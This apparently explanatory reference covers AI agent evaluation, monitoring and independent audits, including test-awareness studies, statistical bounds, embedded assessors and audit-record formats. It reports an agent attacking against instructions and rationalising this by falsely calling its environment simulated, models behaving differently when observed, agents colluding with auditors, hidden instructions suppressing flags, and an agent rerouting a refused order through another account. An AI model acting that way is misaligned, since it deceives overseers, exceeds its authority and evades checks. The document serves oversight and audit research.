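A test is also a poor guide to real use if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. For each model, they chose the questions that worked best on a small sample.

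The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored higher than its predecessors, so models released since may score higher still.

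Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without a prompt. The scores also don't measure whether recognition changes behaviour, and other evidence on that question is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, meaning a difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it appears to be under observation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it don't always go together. But one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

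A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects a grader, or badly because it expects no real harm, so recognition can push a measured rate in either direction. AISI encountered the second possibility when Astra sometimes justified an attack by writing that its surroundings were simulated. Astra found some genuine errors in the simulation, but it also claimed that a 64-character file fingerprint had 63 characters and was therefore probably fake. In some runs it attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may explain part of the increase from Sol to Astra, but they cannot tell how much. The attacks broke the instructions in either case, but it is uncertain whether 29.2% is too high or too low for the same task on a real network.

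### How much a clean result rules out

Even a perfectly realistic test says little about rare failures unless it is very large. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 independent tests, each covering one action, without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

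At that rate, an agent would fail about 3,000 times in a million actions. The true number could be zero, and the tests cannot distinguish between the two.

For other clean results, dividing three by the number of tests gives a good approximation of the upper bound on the failure rate. Two hundred clean runs against the mock flour supplier give an upper bound of about 1.5%. A bound of one failure in a million would take about three million clean tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated company network cost $168, so three million runs at that price would cost roughly $500 million. Shorter tests cost far less, but outside evaluators often lack time as well as money. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, said it had four business days with Astra before release, according to NPR.

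A smaller test than OpenAI's coding simulation could easily have missed a real problem. At the simulation's rate of six serious flags per 10,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 would have had a roughly 53% chance of containing none, if the flags were independent.

Treating test runs as independent is generous. If an evaluator runs 200 scenarios five times each and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 1,000 runs provide only 200 independent observations. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Repeating a scenario helps measure how consistently the agent behaves in it, but five runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of 45% for that scenario. An auditor who relies on a test result therefore needs to know the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

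### What monitoring adds

Monitoring can cover many more tasks than testing can, in the mix that occurs in real use. If a monitor watched a million flour orders, caught every failure and found none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about three per million for orders of that kind. If it caught only 80% of failures, the bound would rise to 3 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000,000), or just under four per million. The 80% figure would have to come from a staged test with known failures, because in ordinary use nobody knows how many failures a monitor missed.

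Monitoring can also reveal behaviour that no tester thought to look for. Souly and colleagues tested for one kind of misconduct and think it very unlikely that they found all the relevant kinds. They could write their scenarios only because earlier incidents had shown what to look for. Similarly, a supplier that noticed refused orders reappearing under other accounts could give evaluators a scenario to test on the next model.

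However, a monitor detects harmful behaviour only once an agent has attempted it, so unless something blocks the attempt, the first evidence may come only as the harm occurs. Lu notes that shutting down an agent cannot necessarily undo a change it has already made to another organisation's systems. A bakery can return forty sacks of flour ordered by mistake, so the agent's supplier can learn from real orders. But the maintainers of widely used software need evaluators to find a model's tendency to attack such projects before the model has access to them.

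## External audits and how independent they are

Before a bakery chain subscribes to the stock-keeping service, it may want an external auditor's opinion on whether the agent orders only through accounts its owners assigned to it. The value of that opinion depends on what the auditor could see and whether the operator could influence the auditor or alter the evidence.

### How an auditor reaches an opinion

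Ghanem and Al-Bander set out seven steps for auditing an agent. The auditor first lists the agent's tools, its credentials and the systems it acts on, which in the flour case should reveal the shared folder with the catering password. The auditor next establishes who pays, hosts and instructs each party, and which technical components the agent shares with the auditor's tools. The auditor then collects records, runs attack tests against the agent and reaches an opinion. The final report gives the findings and how independent the audit was.

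A third party can check much of this work, for instance by comparing the list of credentials with the operator's password store or rerunning a sample of the attack tests. AI tools may gather evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion has to sign it.

An auditor who can reach the agent only through its public interface can send it mock orders but can't see which folders it may open. Charnock and colleagues describe three deeper kinds of access. With access to infrastructure, assessors can attack a company's monitors and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach). With access to staff, they can learn about practices that nobody wrote down, though staff may censor themselves in front of an assessor. With access to internal documents, they can discover that the company tested its safeguards with weak attacks or skipped part of the system.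 Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to need all three, so that assessors can check one source against another. Even with full access, logs are weak evidence if the operator could have rewritten them beforehand.

### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, and usually work in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems over three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research carried out the second, at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in.

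For a company's monitoring of its own agents, Charnock and colleagues propose checks at three points:

- To check coverage, assessors could send agent traffic through the live system and see whether a monitor reads it. They could also examine the rules that route traffic to stronger or weaker monitors.
- To check accuracy, they could attack the monitors while they run, verify the company's published detection rates and look for false alarms in a sample of flags.
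- To check escalation, they could count the flags that later filters discard and measure how long the rest wait before a person reads them.

METR's work at Anthropic dealt with most of the coverage and accuracy checks, but its public account does not mention escalation, the stage at which a correct alert can still lead to no action.

Employee-like access affected what METR found. One of the flaws was the setting that made agent traffic register as something else. METR described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outside tester working through an interface would probably have missed it.

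Besides examining monitoring, embedded assessors could instruct a capable model to try to escape from a working sandbox. They could also examine versions of a model saved partway through training, which can show worrying tendencies that are not visible in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of embedded assessment for security controls.

Both early assessments were narrow. The visit to OpenAI was planned for two days and lasted six. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work.

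Audit findings also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their monitors, models and permissions. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, as in some older industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the US banking regulator keeps staff on site at banks with assets over $500 billion. Those inspectors work for public authorities, whereas embedded AI assessors have so far entered by agreement with the company.

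Under the agreement Charnock and colleagues propose, assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control over them. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the assessors would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. Assessors would raise serious concerns with a named senior employee and then with the board. Charnock and colleagues also favour eventual escalation to government, but acknowledge that this may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary.

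Developers have reason to hesitate over external audits because assessors may overhear trade secrets. Courts can also demand what assessors write, as a US federal court did when it ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, limits on removing notes from the site and a waiting period before an assessor joins a competitor. They accept that some reputational risk is unavoidable, since an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would offer little assurance.

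A continuous embedded assessment could count as third-party monitoring if the assessors observed agents in real use, but it would differ from observation at the receiving end. Embedded assessors can find out whether a monitor stopped a prohibited order or missed it. The flour supplier cannot tell an order that the operator blocked from one that the agent never tried to place, because neither arrives. But the supplier sees orders from every developer's agents, including developers that admit no assessors. An assessor at the company that built the stock-keeping agent's model might have no access to the operator's runtime, let alone the supplier's ledger.

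### Arrangements up to December 2026

Most current arrangements began as promises made in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It includes a pledge, reported by NPR, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

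Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. The partnership is not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

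In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, including METR and the AI research organisations Apollo Research and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He hopes OpenAI will treat this first phase as a step towards that access.

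Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, which build the most capable models, to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with one section of the law. According to Charnock and colleagues, that section requires developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. NPR reported after the accord that no law mandated third-party evaluations or set how extensive they should be. Both can be true if an evaluation means a test of a model, since an auditor might establish compliance from documents and interviews alone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators to test models, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

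### Payment and conflicts of interest

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports, so Accenture has a commercial interest in the success of a company it assesses. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to break the condition on other commercial business.

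Anthropic has defended paying Accenture but not the companies' wider relationship. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. When NPR asked about the possible conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to the two companies' press releases, neither of which addressed the issue.

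The October update lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is looser than the letter's, because a large consulting firm could do substantial business with Anthropic without depending on it.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that free use of AI products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. It shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

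Ties between auditors and the companies they assess would be hard to eliminate. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted legislation for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Charnock and colleagues favour disclosing and managing conflicts over excluding everyone with a past connection. They also suggest rotating assessors between reviews, though each new assessor would then have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

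Even an evaluator that funds its own work depends on the company for time and access. SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies hold all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this.

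The company may also control what the public can read. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, it worked without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR approved the final text.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much evidence such terms can remove. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. Readers could therefore see where evidence was missing, but they had to trust METR's judgement of it.

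Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster. He also said that the review had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Amodei's narrower proposal for embedded evaluators would let a company remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. McCandlish's commercial argument could still justify many redactions under those terms.

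### Grading independence

These disputes are mostly about who controls the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, first circulated in September 2026 and later revised, has separate 0-to-3 scales for control of the auditor, the components that the auditor and agent share, and the evidence's resistance to tampering.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What auditor and agent share (S) | Whose tampering the evidence survives (E) |
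|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, tools, safeguards and hosting | Nobody's; the evidence is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The agent's, but not the provider's; the evidence is provider-controlled logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Anyone's who edits a record after signing; outside witnesses hold digests of the log |
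| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor and secures its access | No learned component; fixed rules that anyone can rerun decide the main checks | Also a provider's attempt to invent records before signing; protected hardware vouches for the code that produced them |

Accenture's work at Anthropic would get a 2 for control. An audit under SB 315 would probably get the same grade because the developer hires the auditor, even though the law requires the audit. METR is hard to place on the scale because it takes no payment from the company, but no third party appointed it. Laws and professional standards also focus mainly on control. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, whose definition of an independent auditor does not cover shared technology or the integrity of the evidence.

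The scale for shared components matters because auditors increasingly use AI agents themselves. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note deceives the agent, it will tend to deceive an auditing agent built on the same model. Adding more auditing agents helps less than it seems. If each pair of n reviewers has correlation ρ between their misses, the number of independent opinions they provide is

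n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between reviewers' errors (ρ) is 0.5, even an unlimited number of reviewers is worth no more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine language-model judges from seven model families, which found that the panel was worth roughly two independent votes, corresponding to a ρ of about 0.44. Using models from different vendors therefore reduces shared errors but may leave many of them in place.

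Even grade 3 on the evidence scale fails if someone compromises the protected hardware, and no grade shows whether the records cover everything relevant. Ghanem and Al-Bander address coverage through a separate statement of scope.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, g = min(P, S, E). The argument for this rule is that anyone seeking an undeserved clean opinion needs to defeat only one safeguard. For example, if a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events, the grades are P = 3, S = 0 and E = 0, so the overall grade is 0.

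### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an invented agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any that do not match. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note suppresses a flag, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details gets through, an operator rewrites the log of flagged items afterwards, and the agent colludes with an auditing agent to hide a finding.

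The model estimates how likely an audit is to find and report a fault that the procurement agent missed:

chance of reporting the fault = chance of reporting what the audit finds × chance that the auditor catches the fault × evidence gate

The evidence gate is 1 if the records are good enough to reveal the fault and 0 otherwise. Provider-controlled logs are enough to reveal the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice, but the rewritten log and the secret cooperation require evidence of at least grade 2. The chance that the auditor reports what the audit finds rises with the grade for control, from 0 for self-review to 0.6, 0.9 and 1 at successive grades.

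Suppose an internal audit team reads the provider's logs and uses a second agent from the same model family as the procurement agent. Suppose also that the procurement agent misses 100 of every 1,000 faults, and that 90 of those 100 have a cause that also defeats the auditing agent. The auditing agent catches about 9.9 of the remaining ten, and the team reports 60% of those it catches. The audit therefore reports 5.9% of the missed faults that involve hidden instructions or duplicate invoices, and none of those that involve a rewritten log or secret cooperation.

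Next, suppose an external firm uses separate technology and attested records (those protected to evidence grade 3). Only five of the 100 missed faults now have a shared cause. The auditor catches 85.9 of the 100 and reports 90% of those. It therefore reports 77.3% of the missed faults when they involve hidden instructions or secret cooperation, the two types on which this audit does worst.

| Audit | Grades (P, S, E) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
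|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, signed and witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk uses | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
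| External firm, separate technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator-appointed auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The regulator-appointed auditor in the last row has the top grades for control and technology, but it scores zero on two faults because someone who controls the provider's logs could have removed every trace of them. An embedded assessor who relies on a developer's unsigned logs has the same weakness, even if the assessor is free to publish.

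An external firm that uses the agent's own model family does much worse on three of the four faults than an internal team with separate technology and attested records. A company whose only step toward independence is hiring an outside firm may therefore gain little. The two rows also differ in evidence grade, but in the model used for this comparison, the records in both are good enough to reveal all four faults.

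### How far the numbers hold

All these percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits. The 46% share of common causes behind component grade 2 comes from the panel of language-model judges, which scored text rather than performing audits, and it is only an upper limit. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the same data also fit a model in which no fault defeats every reviewer.

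Ghanem and Al-Bander tested how much their assumptions affect the results. The internal team's 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the share of common causes varies between 80% and 95% and the chance of reporting between 0.4 and 0.8. The external firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8% if fixed rules help only with the faults they can settle outright. The worst-case gap between the two audits remains under every alternative they tried. The zeros do not depend on any of the percentages, but they depend on the assumption that provider-controlled logs can never reveal the rewritten log or the secret cooperation. A careless operator might leave traces that an auditor could find.

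The results also depend on the choice of faults. None of the four faults requires evidence above grade 2. When Ghanem and Al-Bander added a fifth, in which the provider invents records before signing them, every audit with evidence below grade 3 scored zero in its worst case. This included the minimum proposed for high-risk uses.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also have doubts about the weakest-link rule, which takes the minimum grade. They compared it with other ways of combining the grades across all 64 possible combinations. Averaging overstated the worst-case protection in 92.2% of them, taking the minimum in 26.6%, and multiplying in 15.6%. Multiplying also ranked the audits slightly better, but it understated protection more often than the minimum did. They keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read and directs attention to the weakest safeguard.

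The rule also assumes that a 2 on one scale is comparable to a 2 on another, which nobody has established. Worst-case results for audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6%. The internal team with separate technology has an overall grade of 1, so it fails the proposed high-risk minimum, but its worst-case result is better than that of an audit that just meets the minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the overall grade only as a summary.

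The model leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look excellent. It also omits testing that human auditors do themselves, so the 5.9% understates what a competent internal team might find. In the one outside application so far, a company that provides verification services graded its own records, so Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the result as an illustration.

A proposed experiment would replace the assumed values with measured ones. Researchers would plant the five faults in test agents, have auditing agents with different degrees of shared technology look for them, and count how many each auditor catches. They would also run panels of three or more auditors from the same model family, since smaller panels cannot show whether some faults escape every auditor from that family.

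## What a receiver's record of agent behaviour would contain

An auditor who doubts the stock-keeping firm's log could ask the flour supplier for its own record of the two orders. Many online services already keep similar records. GitHub is a platform for storing and sharing code, and its *Audit log events for your organization* lists what it records for events such as a change to a customer's payment plan. The fields include the time, the account, the user, a request number, the software that sent the request, and the permissions attached to the access token (a digital pass that a program presents).

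Nothing in that list reliably shows whether a person or an agent made a request. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, log entries for actions by its own agent, Copilot, identify the actor as an agent and give the number of the session that produced the action. GitHub can add this information because it runs Copilot. The flour supplier deals with an agent that another company runs, so its record would also need to include how it worked out who or what was ordering.

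### Two proposed formats

Figuera's Sello scheme specifies a short receipt that a service would write whenever it received an agent's call. The receipt's body has six required fields: an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, a result status and the time. A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint computed from content, and changing one character changes the whole fingerprint. The service may add other fields. In Figuera's implementation, the body is 234 bytes, about two or three lines of text.

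Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, cover more of the agent's activity. They published the proposal in May 2026 as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* and revised it in September. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Both versions propose the same four record types:

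- Interaction Records cover what passes between a user and an agent, such as instructions and approvals, as well as conversations between agents.
- Action Records cover calls to tools and services.
- Delegation Records cover transfers of authority, for instance when an agent hands part of a task to a subagent.
- Authorization Transition Records cover changes in what an agent may do, such as a new approval or an expired permission.

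In the flour case, the bakery's instruction would go in an Interaction Record and each order in an Action Record. If the bakery had approved the use of the catering account at 09:15, an Authorization Transition Record would show it. The supplier could write only the Action Records, because it saw only the orders.

The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, its field names are placeholders, and it expires in March 2027 unless Kühlewind and Birkholz renew it. In July 2026 the IETF declined Kühlewind's (2026) request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, for a session on forming a working group.

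The draft is also unclear about who writes an Action Record. In its overview, the agent writes it, but the definition places the record "at the boundary where the action took effect", which suggests the service does. Another passage has services record each request as they observed it, regardless of what the agent reported, yet none of the four types is specifically for those records. A final specification would have to settle this, because an Action Record written by the agent would be an operator log.

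### Nine fields

The list of fields in the table below was compiled for this reference, and no service or standard uses it. The last two columns compare the list with a Sello receipt and the draft's sample Action Record, in which an agent creates a calendar event.

| Field | What the receiver would enter | Sello receipt | Sample Action Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent sent the request, and how the receiver established this | An identifier derived from the access token | An agent ID |
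| Operator identity | Which organisation runs the agent, and how the receiver established this | Missing | Missing |
| Owner | On whose behalf the agent acted | No field, but the service encrypts the receipt to the owner's key | A user ID |
| Authorization shown | The account or permission presented, with its limits | A hash of the token, outside the body | Permissions and their expiry time |
| Request as received | What the agent asked for | The type of action and a hash of the input | The type of call, the service and the operation, without the content |
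| Result | Success, error or refusal, with the reason | A status and a hash of the output | Missing |
| Effect | What changed in the receiver's systems | Missing | Missing |
| Time | When the request arrived | Included | Included |
| Links to earlier attempts | Related requests, and how the receiver connected them | Missing | IDs for the whole task and for the event that led to the action |

Sello records outcomes better than the draft does, though the draft records more of the context. A Sello receipt for the 09:14 order would have the status "denied", but the service would have to add its own field to mention the credit limit. The draft's sample Action Record has no field for a refusal. This may change, since the draft expects services to record outcomes and recommends that Action Records refer to tool outputs by hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, already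 makes the outcome a mandatory field in its logging format for agent systems.

Even together, the Sello receipt and the sample Action Record would not show who operated the agent, what effect the request had or how the receiver identified the sender. A record should include the method of identification because names are easy to fake. An order might arrive with a line of text naming the stock-keeping agent, which any program could copy. A network address that the stock-keeping firm publishes as its own is harder to fake, but the firm's other agents may share it. The strongest evidence would be a signature made with a private key that only this agent's software holds. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend short-lived credentials tied to such a key, so that a stolen credential is useless without the key.

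The identifier in a Sello receipt is weaker evidence, because someone who captures an access token can reuse it. The identifier also depends on the token, so if the bakery's two accounts had separate tokens, the two flour orders would appear in the supplier's receipts to come from different agents.

The draft's trace ID, which identifies the whole task, could solve this problem because an agent would pass the same ID to every service it called during the task. But like any agent identifier, it works only if the agent's side attaches it. The supplier should therefore also record links it finds itself, such as a matching quantity and delivery address, and mark them as inferred.

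Result and effect need separate fields because a service's reply may not match what changed in its systems. The supplier might accept an order and cancel it an hour later because it has run out of flour. Errors are especially ambiguous. If the supplier's system reserved forty sacks then crashed before replying, the agent would see only a failure and might well order forty more.

### The record of the flour orders

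Suppose the supplier had filled in all nine fields that morning. Suppose also that both requests came from the stock-keeping firm's network address, but only the first named the stock-keeping agent.

| Field | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Stock-keeping agent; named in the request, not verified | None given |
| Operator identity | Stock-keeping firm; matched to its published network address | Stock-keeping firm; matched to the same address |
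| Owner | The bakery, as holder of the main account | The bakery, as holder of the catering account |
| Authorization shown | Main account password, valid | Catering account password, valid |
| Request as received | 40 sacks of flour, for delivery to the bakery | 40 sacks of flour, for delivery to the bakery |
| Result | Refused: credit limit reached | Accepted |
| Effect | None | 40 sacks reserved and charged to the catering account |
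| Time | 09:14, by the supplier's clock | 09:16, by the supplier's clock |
| Links to earlier attempts | None found | Same product, quantity, delivery address and network address as the 09:14 order; inferred by the supplier |

An auditor with only this record could be fairly confident that software run by the stock-keeping firm placed both orders. The evidence is the network address, since the name in the first request is unverified and the second request gives no name. The supplier should write "none given" in that field instead of leaving it blank, so that the auditor can tell a request without a name from a gap in the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly say that if evidence of the system on which an agent was running is unavailable, its absence is relevant to the audit and can be recorded.

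### Observation and judgement

The supplier knows that it refused an order and then accepted the same order through another account, but it lacks the facts to judge whether the agent exceeded its authority. A valid password shows only that the sender had the password. The supplier's record would be the same whether or not the bakery had approved the change of account.

| What the supplier observed | Possible judgement | Fact needed to decide | Who has it |
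|---|---|---|---|
| A refused order came back through another account | The agent exceeded its authority | Which accounts the bakery had allowed it to use by 09:16 | The bakery |
| The second order came two minutes after the refusal | The agent deliberately worked around the refusal | What the agent read and wrote in between | The stock-keeping firm |
| The order was for forty sacks | The agent ordered too much | The stock level and the reordering rule | The bakery and the stock-keeping firm |
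| One customer holds both accounts | The second order breached the supplier's credit terms | Whether the limit applies to each account or to the customer | The supplier |

The supplier can settle the credit question alone because it wrote the credit terms. Receivers can generally judge breaches of their own rules, such as a website's ban on automated purchases, without knowing anything about the agent's task. On other questions, the supplier should keep its suspicions out of the record of the event. If it recorded the result as "exceeded its authority" and the bakery then produced an approval, the entry would be false, and others might already have copied it.

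Kühlewind and Birkholz assign the judgement to an auditor, who compares the recorded actions with the user's intent and the permissions in force at the time. In an example from the September version of their draft, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. The airline's record could be accurate and show an ordinary sale. To find out which agent made the mistake, the user would need to know what each agent had asked the next one to do.

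Permissions can also change during a task, so an auditor has to check when each one took effect. The draft's sample Action Record shows an agent creating a calendar event at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar. The sample Authorization Transition Record, which has the same trace ID, shows the user adding that permission at 10:02. Kühlewind and Birkholz probably did not mean these illustrative samples to be consistent with each other. An auditor who found this mismatch in real records would have to establish whether the agent had acted too early, a clock was wrong or the user was restoring a permission withdrawn moments before.

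### Declared scope

A record can be genuine and accurate but still describe only part of an event. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every record that supports an audit opinion to have a declared scope, a statement of whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what the observer excluded, with a reason for each kind of exclusion.

They take the idea from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, the verification company that graded its own records by their method. In October 2026 Hillier reported figures from Certisyn's register of public web addresses, which the company had checked for changes. The register covered 3,413 addresses and 4,734 observations. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses (2.4%) because its software might have read only part of their content. The software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 of the addresses had returned exactly that amount. The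 other eight had returned compressed data that the software cut off at the limit, and that expanded beyond the limit when decompressed.

The hash of a truncated page is correct only for the part that the software read, so it would stay the same if the end of the page changed later. Even if Certisyn signed the hash and stored it where nobody could alter it, it would still mislead anyone who took it for a hash of the whole page.

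Hillier's data also show that the changes an observer can detect depend on what it records. The hashes of 298 pages changed between observations, but 294 of those pages kept the same length, so Certisyn would have missed 98.7% of the changes if it had compared only lengths. Similarly, a flour supplier that recorded only the number of sacks in each order would miss a switch from white flour to rye.

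The figures show that records were incomplete in a working system whose operator was trying to keep them accurate. They come from one company's measurements of its own register and concern web addresses, so they don't measure how often records of agent actions are incomplete.

Ghanem and Al-Bander keep declared scope separate from their grades for evidence because someone can tamper with a complete record, while an incomplete one may be impossible to alter. Under their protocol, an auditor reports the share of important records that have a declared scope. A record without a declared scope can support conclusions only about what the observer saw.

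The supplier's declaration for March might state that its record includes every order placed through the API, except those placed during two hours on the 12th when logging failed. It might also say that the record excludes website and telephone orders, which another system handles, and that some late-March orders were still awaiting delivery. An auditor would then know that the agent may have placed other orders through the website that the record does not show.

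### Full content or hashes

The supplier also has to decide how much of each request to keep. If it keeps the full content, an auditor can later ask questions nobody had thought of when the order arrived. For example, they could search a year of orders for refused requests that came back in a slightly different form, or check whether a delivery note contained hidden instructions for an agent.

Full content also exposes the people and businesses behind the orders. The bakery's order history would show how much it bakes and when it runs short, which a rival would like to know. Delivery notes might include employees' names and phone numbers. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that records of agent activity inherently contain a lot of information about users, their intentions and the data that agents process for them.

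An auditor can learn much less from a hash. If the operator later produces the text of an order, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the supplier's record. Even an extra space would change the hash, so Sello converts each request to a standard form before hashing it. A matching hash shows only that the two texts are the same, not what the agent was doing. If each flour order included the account name, the two orders would have completely different hashes, and an auditor with only the hashes could not tell that the agent had repeated a refused order.

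Hashes also protect predictable content poorly. If the supplier sells 200 products in quantities of up to 1,000, there are only 200,000 possible combinations. Someone who knew the format could hash every possible order on a laptop within seconds and look for a match, unless each order also contained something unpredictable, such as a long random number. Sello guards against this by encrypting the receipt's body so that only the owner can read the hashes.

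The supplier could instead store a few details in readable form, such as the product, quantity and reason for refusal, and hash the rest. The repeated order would then be visible, but the names in the delivery note would not. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future formats to let a public log hold only a hash while the content stays elsewhere under access controls. If a record has to include a tool's output directly, they recommend that the format support encrypting the output so that only a particular auditor can read it.

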